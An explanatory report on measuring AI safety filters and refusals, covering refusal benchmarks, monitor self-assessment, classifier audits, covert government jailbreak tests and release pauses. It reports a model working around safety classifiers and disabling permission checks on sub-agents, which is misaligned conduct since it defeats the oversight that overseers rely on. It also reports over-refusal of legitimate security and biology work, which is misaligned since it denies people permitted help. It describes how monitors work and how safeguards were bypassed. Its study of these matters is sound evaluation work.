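Outside testers sometimes get access to several versions of a system. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 had access to the model with its normal filters, the model with the filters disabled, and a helpful-only or base model.

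### Whose refusal was it?

Researchers without such access can't switch a company's filter off, though they may be able to tell from the responses that it was running. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 biology prompts, five times each, to 19 models in May 2026. The prompts came in 47 sets of three, and each set asked for the same kind of protein work on targets of increasing risk, labelled benign, borderline and dual-use. The three prompts in one set asked for proteins that would bind to a human cell receptor, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

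The researchers work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that builds AI tools for biology, and therefore have a commercial interest in models that refuse less. They have published their main prompts and their code, so others can check the results.

Four of the models were versions of Claude. Together they refused 43.8% of the benign prompts, 93.1% of the borderline ones and 100% of the dual-use ones, while the other models averaged 12.9%, 16.5% and 25.2%. Of the 2,223 Claude refusals, 99.8% carried the same reason code, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals were a few standard messages rather than the result of the model reasoning about each case. They attribute the refusals to Anthropic's whole service, including its filters, rather than to the model weights alone.

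The 99.8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the study automatically gave the "safety policy" code to responses marked as filtered. If a filter did most of the blocking, the figure would be close to 100% regardless of what the model might have written.

Other results support the same conclusion more strongly. On a separate set of 15 clearly dangerous prompts, every Claude refusal was marked as filtered. The overwhelming majority of refusals were also marked as filtered in a follow-up test of two Claude models under four different sets of opening instructions. Changing the instructions moved the Claude models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three other models in the follow-up. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also disagreed on only 6 of 703 matched trials, as one would expect if both were behind the same filter.

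RefusalBench therefore shows little about how Claude would respond to these prompts without the filter. Claude might refuse nearly all the dual-use prompts or answer most of them.

This also affects the study's comparison of Claude versions. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. The researchers call this a calibration regression and suggest that training may have made the model more cautious. Given how they describe the access path, a stricter filter would explain the rise just as well. Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biology blocks by updating the filter.

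### Ranking by Youden's J

A refusal rate gives the highest score to a system that refuses everything. To correct for this, Weidener and colleagues also ranked the models by Youden's J, which is

J = catch rate − false-block rate

Youden's J is 1 for a system that refuses every dangerous request and no harmless ones. It is 0 for a system that refuses everything, refuses nothing or decides at random. Unlike precision, J doesn't depend on the proportion of requests that are dangerous.

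RefusalBench counts any refusal as a block, whether it came from the model or a filter. The catch rate is the share of dual-use prompts refused, and the false-block rate is the share of benign prompts refused. The last column of the table uses the 15 clearly dangerous prompts instead of the dual-use ones.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Rank by refusals | J | Rank by J | J with clearly dangerous prompts |
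|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 1 | 0.038 | 13 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 2 | 0.234 | 7 | 0.234 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 5 | 0.677 | 2 | 0.677 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 7 | 0.787 | 1 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 10 | 0.132 | 8 | 0.922 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model but barely distinguished between benign and dual-use prompts, so it fell to 13th. Grok 4.20 rose from seventh to first because it refused very few benign prompts.

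Grok's first place on J doesn't make it the safest, because J treats missing 1% of dangerous requests as equal to blocking 1% of harmless ones. If the catch rate counted double, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score 2 × 1.000 − 0.323 = 1.677 and Grok 2 × 0.817 − 0.030 = 1.604, so Grok would lose first place. A company worried about a catastrophic leak could reasonably prefer that weighting, while a research lab that needs help with ordinary proteins might prefer J.

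The choice of "dangerous" prompts matters even more for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It refused 96% of the clearly dangerous prompts but only 17% of the dual-use ones. The dual-use prompts are framed as legitimate research, and no experts judged which of them a model should refuse, so Gemini's low J may mean that it misses real danger or that it correctly helps scientists. Gemini also often gave partial help with caveats, which counts as not refusing when J is calculated.

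### Open and closed models on one scale

In December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index that scores models on both harmful and harmless requests. It focuses on harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out topics such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This avoids much of RefusalBench's difficulty with dual-use prompts.

If R is the share of harmful requests refused and C the share of harmless requests answered, a simple average of the two would be

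(R + C) / 2 = (1 + J) / 2

because C is 1 minus the false-block rate. A simple average would therefore rank models exactly as J does. The index gives R more weight, so it favours cautious systems somewhat more.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the company tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters running, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. The aim is to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. Someone who downloads an open model can leave the filter out, but a customer of a closed service still faces any filter the developer runs.

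This is realistic, but it means the index compares a model plus its filter with a model alone. Suppose a closed model and an open one would each give harmful answers to 30% of harmful requests, and the closed model's filter catches 90% of those answers. If blocks count as refusals, the closed system would refuse 97% of the requests and the open model 70%, although the models themselves are equally likely to give a harmful answer. An open model with better training could still rank lower.

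This ranking could mislead a bank choosing a model for its own customers. If the bank adds a good filter to the open model, the system its customers use will be safer than the index suggests. The ranking is useful to someone worried about attackers who choose their own tools, because an attacker can run the open model without a filter.

The cloud company Ubicloud uses the opposite rule in its comparison of open and closed models. If a provider's input filter blocks a prompt before the model reads it, Ubicloud leaves that prompt out of the model's score and reports it separately. This comes closer to testing the model itself, but it doesn't show how the model would have handled the blocked prompts. Suppose a provider blocks 60 of 100 harmful prompts and the model answers 10 of the other 40. The attack success rate is 25% under Ubicloud's rule and 10% for the model and filter together. With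 the filter off, it could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on how many of the blocked prompts the model would have answered. Each provider's filter also blocks different prompts, so the models are scored on different sets of prompts.

### When the model's own weakness matters

For most users of a chatbot, a weak model behind a strong filter is as safe as the filter makes it. But there are several ways for people to reach the model without that protection:

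- **Stolen or released weights.** Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the company's filters don't exist.
- **Exempted customers.** Organisations approved for Mythos work with looser filters, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites more of them to apply.
- **Other access routes.** A company may offer the same model through several interfaces, business partners or internal tools with different filters. The September system card says that Fable 5.1 falls back to the older model on "most interfaces", which leaves some where a flag has another effect.
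- **A filter outage.** A software fault can leave the model answering with no working check.
- **Harms outside the filter's remit.** A filter trained on weapons and cyberattacks won't necessarily stop anything else.

Some of the model's trained habits matter more when customers are exempt from some filters. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse and accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Fable's filters can catch some of the consequences, but Mythos users face fewer filters. In the company's internal use, Mythos 5.1 also occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases, together with those in which it started other agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

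Outages matter more as filters improve. Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of harmful answers but is down 1% of the time, and the model behind it produces harmful answers to 86% of jailbreak prompts. The filter's misses would let through harmful answers to about 0.09% of the prompts, while outages would let through ten times as many, 0.86%. If the model produced harmful answers to only 2% of the prompts, outages would let through 0.02%. With a filter this accurate, training the model or making the service more reliable would probably stop more harmful answers than improving the classifier.

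The choice of which subjects a filter covers has the widest effect, because it leaves other subjects unfiltered even when the filter works as intended. Davies, who found that safeguards against other harms took far less time to bypass than those against biological misuse, says this limited coverage is why a model can look very robust in its system card and still produce toxic text that users post online soon after its release. The card may be accurate about the subjects the filter covers, but on other subjects the main protection is the model's own training.

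### Which result should count?

One position is that only results for the guarded system should count, because that is the only version the public uses. Xin and colleagues criticise earlier jailbreak research for testing models without the filters that normally surround them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* likewise ranks systems as deployed. On this view, developers should be free to put protection wherever it works best. If a company moves a safeguard from training into a filter, and the model therefore stops refusing ordinary medical questions, the product has improved, even though the model would score worse when tested alone.

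The unfiltered result is also easy to misuse. A headline that Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98% of attempts could make readers think anyone with an account can get them.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies must report test results both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows the worst case, in which an attacker bypasses all of them or steals the weights, but nobody can judge the risk to the public from those results alone. Testing with safeguards shows whether they work. If a company reports only that test, a model may look safe merely because it doesn't know enough to be dangerous, and its safeguards may fail when a more capable version is released.

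Researchers tested the idea on four models. They first asked multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry that were mild enough not to trigger filters, then rewrote the questions as realistic harmful requests.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
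| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 seem equally worrying if judged only by knowledge, and o1 seems no more worrying than Gemini if judged only by compliance, even though o1 would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues make a good case for reporting two numbers, but they didn't compare models with filters on and off. They had no access to the models without their safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a stand-in. In their proposal, "before safeguards" also means before refusal training, which corresponds to the helpful-only version. A company could therefore follow their advice without revealing how the trained model behaves when only the filter fails.

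Each position is right for different decisions. Someone deciding whether to let the public use a service mainly needs the results for the guarded system, but a decision to release the weights, exempt a customer or rely on one filter requires the unguarded results too. Developers often have the unguarded results already because they test capability without filters, so publishing them should take little extra work. Giving outsiders access to an unfiltered model is riskier, and Bowen and colleagues recommend strict security for government testers who get it.

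The most useful comparison runs the same prompts with the filter on and off, as Sharma and colleagues did. A block rate measured with the filter on can't be subtracted from a capability score measured in a different test with it off.

### What rules and standards ask for

Bowen and colleagues found that, as of mid-2025, OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had published results only for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, and Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

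*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a voluntary standard published that August, covers reports on chemical and biological tests. At a minimum, a developer should list the relevant safeguards and state whether the testers tried to bypass them. If they instead tested a version with safeguards removed, the report should label that version and show its results beside those of the safeguarded model. A developer that tried some jailbreaks on the safeguarded model can therefore meet the minimum without publishing any results with the safeguards off. Full compliance requires stating which safeguards were active for every version tested, how hard the testers tried to bypass them and how much refusals affected the scores.

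Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories are expected to give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Neither includes a requirement to publish results from the same tests with filters on and off. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers these rules, among others, and that under this framework outside evaluators test model versions with refusal training, without it, or both.

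Companies' safety frameworks are often vague about how they will measure safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 23% for its plans to monitor whether its safeguards stay good enough. The company wrote that monitoring after release might lead it to update its safeguards, but it didn't clearly commit to measuring them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, some of which still lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. Without a threshold, a company can publish results with the filter on and off and still not say what difference between them would stop a release.

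## Records from deployed filters and outside audits

Once a filter is running, its developer can count every flag it raises on real traffic. Developers mostly publish a single flag rate, which mainly shows how often the filter interferes with harmless users.

### Flag rates in production

Anthropic has published two such rates. Its 2025 filter added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary Claude traffic. Its 2026 system flagged 0.05% of exchanges when Cunningham and colleagues ran it on traffic without blocking anything. Because dangerous exchanges are rare, an excellent filter could have almost the same flag rate as a useless one.

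False flags can't outnumber all flags, so the 2026 system's false-block rate was at most about 0.05%. But the developers choose their thresholds to keep false blocks low, and a low flag rate shows that they succeeded but not how much protection they gave up.

A silent trial also doesn't show how people respond to being blocked. One student may rephrase a blocked question three times and add four flags, while another gives up after one. The rate with blocking switched on could therefore differ from 0.05%, even with the same filter and users.

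It also matters whether a flag rate and a red-teaming result come from the same filter. In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with these filters. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the deployed classifiers might be less robust than the ones outsiders had attacked, because they were smaller and designed to produce fewer false blocks. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their production system in both the traffic trial and a bug bounty.

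According to the 2025 report, Anthropic did not set a numerical target for its filters because it thought it impossible to confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe from AI-assisted CBRN weapons. It instead set a qualitative goal of putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm.

### Traffic the filter never read

A flag rate covers only the traffic that passes through the filter. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

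The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. At a rate of 0.05%, the filter would have raised about 66,500 flags on those exchanges, nearly all of them presumably false. It raised none, so anyone looking for suspicious conversations later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. That is reassuring, but the count depends on another model's judgement, and because that model read only the human messages, it could have missed requests whose danger was clear only from the answer.

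Access is the more serious weakness. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that would have stopped even a low-skilled attacker. According to Constantin, Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer. That person would not have needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers.

### A monitor scored by another classifier

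Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. Zhang and colleagues explain that the system adds a short instruction after each response. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

The user doesn't see any of this. The check takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and the software still holds those calculations in memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the check adds less than 2% to the computation.

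At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags and 94% of the high-priority ones. Larger models do better. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the smallest flagged about 16% and the largest 96% at the same false-positive rate. The developers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, but the monitor still caught those kinds of misuse almost as often.

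These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 80 of 100 harmful conversations. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 80, or about 62. It might flag none of the other 20 or all of them, so its true catch rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

The false-positive rate has the same weakness. If self-assessment correctly flags a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts the flag as a false positive, so a monitor could score worse in cases where it is more accurate than the classifier.

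Training may also have raised the agreement. According to 凤凰网, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the assessments that Claude first learned from, and later training rewarded priority scores close to that model's. If the stronger classifier misses the same kinds of harm as Mythos Preview, Claude and the classifier will agree on some harmful conversations that both wrongly pass.

The monitor's findings in use are better evidence of its value. Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reports one case in which Anthropic traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single business customer and sent the evidence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, the monitor led the company to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

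These cases also show weaknesses in the older safeguards. One customer had committed over 100,000 violations, and Anthropic learned of them only after adding a different kind of check. But the total amount of hidden misuse is unknown, so nobody can tell whether the monitor found most of it or a small part.

O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that the model is checking itself. If a jailbreak has persuaded Claude to help, it may also persuade Claude that the conversation was harmless. A small external classifier is less able to interpret the context, but a jailbreak that worked on Claude doesn't necessarily work on it. O'Shei expects companies to need both kinds of check.

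The objection is a good one, and self-assessment does perform poorly as a live filter. When the developers used it to block attacks, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The Chinese article gives a different explanation, that attackers learn from each block what to change. Both effects may have contributed.

Anthropic therefore uses it silently, so attackers get no such feedback. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team. Grouping makes a 1% false-positive rate much more tolerable. If the errors are independent, a harmless user who has 20 conversations in a day has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, but only a 0.1% chance of three or more.

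For some users, false flags won't be independent across conversations. A security researcher who asks about malware all day could collect many of them because the conversations resemble one another. Misses aren't independent either, since a jailbreak that hides one conversation from the monitor will probably hide the next. Silent monitoring also lets the harmful answer through, so it suits misuse that takes time. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expects a non-expert attempting a CBRN weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which would give reviewers a chance to step in.

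### Precision and catch rates for images

Precision is easier to measure on live traffic than the catch rate, because reviewers need to check only what the filter flagged. If they examine 500 randomly chosen flags and confirm 360, the precision is about 72%. This mainly requires a random sample and reviewers who can tell harmful material from harmless.

OpenAI (2026) distinguishes offline from online evaluation in the November 16 model card for its new classifier of child sexual abuse images. Offline evaluation uses images with known labels, while online evaluation uses images as they arrive from users.

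OpenAI could estimate that the new classifier finds about as many abusive images as the old tool, from 48% fewer flags, without knowing how many abusive images are in the traffic. Let D be that unknown number, and let T₁ and T₂ be the numbers of abusive images that reviewers find among the two tools' flags. The catch rates are T₁/D and T₂/D, so

c₁ / c₂ = T₁ / T₂

and D cancels out. If T₁ and T₂ are about equal, so are the catch rates, but they could both be 95% or both be 40%.

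Newsroom America lists results reported by three companies that tried the classifier early. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

The three figures measure different things, so they can't be averaged or used to rank the companies. The first is the precision of high-confidence flags only, so precision over all flags is probably lower. The second, the share of bans, depends partly on invideo AI's own rules, because a company may decide not to ban someone even when a flag is correct. The third is a catch rate for one kind of image.

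Reviewers also can't learn from live precision whom the filter fails to protect. OpenAI found the lower catch rate for images tagged as showing Black children by testing on images with known labels. Reviewers who saw only live flags could have confirmed almost all of them and never noticed the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that other makers of such classifiers don't publish comparable cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their tools do better. They praise OpenAI for the disclosure and argue that fear of criticism and liability has kept others from doing the same.

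The earlier *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives detailed catch rates for OpenAI's filters but not their precision in live use. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and ran them through its image generator. One filter reads the prompt and another examines the image. An AI grader decided which images broke the rules, using the consensus of ten judgements.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
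|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Share of all images that were safe or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The filters caught a smaller share of forbidden images in thinking mode, but the overall result was slightly better because that mode produced fewer of them. OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The forbidden images it still produced were presumably harder to recognise. The catch rates alone would therefore misleadingly make thinking mode look more dangerous.

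The two checks missed the same images only slightly more often than independent checks would have. In standard mode, 3.9% of the forbidden images got past both checks, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses had been independent. In thinking mode, the share was 12.5%, compared with an expected 12.0%. The two checks were far closer to independent than the pairs of AI judges that Yang tested, probably because one check reads text and the other examines a picture. However, an image that both the image check and the grader wrongly passed would not be counted as forbidden, which would make the filters look better and more independent than they are.

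OpenAI warns that these prompts don't represent production traffic. The card gives no false-block rate, so the 96.1% could come from a precise filter or from one that also stops many harmless pictures. OpenAI also built a 772-image test set for pictures that might help someone make a biological weapon, but it reports only that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text filters, without giving figures.

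### Who gets blocked by mistake

False blocks fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, and an average over all traffic hides this. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 is legitimate security work, and a filter blocks 40% of those exchanges and 0.01% of everything else. Its overall block rate is 0.05%, low enough that most users would never notice the filter, even though a security professional would find the system close to unusable.

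Fable 5 drew this kind of complaint within days of its release in June 2026. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, who said the system rejected anything even indirectly connected with security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, complained that the system treated a request for secure code as security work instead of good programming practice. The system then switched the conversation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. He suspected the filter was reacting to keywords.

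Reddit users reported that Fable refused nearly every request for a security audit or an analysis of a flaw, according to *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site cnBeta. Writing secure code and reviewing code for flaws help prevent attacks, so blocking requests for either can leave software less safe.

Complaints show which kinds of harmless request the filter stops, which the company can't learn by counting blocks. They can't be used to calculate a false-block rate, because people who have no trouble rarely post about it. Anthropic had also deliberately made the filter broad as a safety margin, so many of the blocks people complained about were intended. Suiche partly accepted this reasoning. He thought it better to start with strict limits and relax them than to start with limits that were too loose, and he expected Anthropic to refine the filter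 as it worked with security companies.

Biologists had similar problems. Anthropic later revised Fable 5's biology filter, and the revision removed most of the blocks in the company's own tests. Most of what the first version blocked was therefore material that Anthropic later decided it could allow.

The usual remedy is an exemption programme, such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic already exempted some customers from its CBRN classifiers in 2025. Its staff checked each customer by hand to see whether it was a legitimate organisation, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information.

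The programmes help people who regularly do sensitive work and can prove it, but they do less for a programmer who wants secure code once a month and may not think of it as security work. They also create a new way around the filter. Anthropic lists abuse of trusted users' exemptions as a possible route of attack, and pays outside firms to watch for stolen access keys, especially those of exempt organisations.

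False flags could also threaten a user's account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, treats real-time blocks separately from suspected violations, for which the company may warn users or limit or end their access. The distinction matters to security researchers, whose normal work can trigger many blocks in a day.

### Covert tests by a government auditor

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO dated its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, October 16 and released it on November 18. According to the report, prompts to the chatbots produced feasible information for planning and carrying out attacks.

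GAO used two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO picked the four most used platforms as of April and randomly assigned each to one scenario. Two platforms gave information for the bombing and two for the grid attack. GAO labels the platforms A to D, and its summary doesn't match the labels to products.

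In every case, GAO's prompts triggered safeguards such as a denial, the removal of information or the suspension of an account. The testers got around them with common techniques and had a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It says the information was not new, but that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

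Because the tests were covert, the testers faced refusals, filters and account suspensions as ordinary users would, so the tests covered more of a company's defences than a laboratory test of a classifier does. In the spring of 2026, testers using well-known methods got past the combined safeguards of each of these four services on at least one dangerous subject. A block at the start of a conversation was therefore poor evidence that the attempt had failed.

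The four tests, one scenario per platform, can't establish a success rate. GAO chose the scenarios after consulting experts, so they were not a random sample of possible attacks. Even with a random sample, four successes in four would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 47%. The results also can't be used to rank the platforms, because a bombing plan may be easier or harder to obtain than a plan for a grid attack.

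The testers couldn't tell which safeguard failed, because they had no access to the models with the filters off. The removal of information sounds more like filtering than a refusal by the model.

The two GAO scenarios involved a conventional bomb, a drone and firearms, which can kill many people but are not among the subjects that developers guard most closely. Anthropic built its best-tested classifiers to guard against CBRN weapons. Obtaining a plan in under 12 hours is therefore consistent with the much longer times that bounty participants needed to break the CBRN filters. The result also supports Davies's finding that protection is uneven across subjects.

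It is harder to judge how much the chatbots would help a real attacker. GAO found the plans viable, but its testers did not carry them out, and the 12-hour limit applies to testers who may have been more or less skilled than an attacker. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. To measure the help directly, researchers would have to give comparable people the same planning task, some with a chatbot and some with only a search engine. Bot Mutiny reports that company officials generally responded that they would keep improving safety.

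### The release pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after GAO released its report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep pace with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harm.

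On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would also delay training its next model by at least six weeks. This delay is separate from the release pause, which has no fixed length. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the training delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei denied that any particular incident had caused it.

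In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. This makes the filter part of the decision to release a model. A filter that was good enough for one model may be inadequate for a more capable successor.

The decision has a commercial cost for Anthropic, which had gone public on November 19. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar rule on every developer. Ortutay reports that the proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and a power to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic's pause applies only to new models, so models it has already released remain available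 behind their existing filters.
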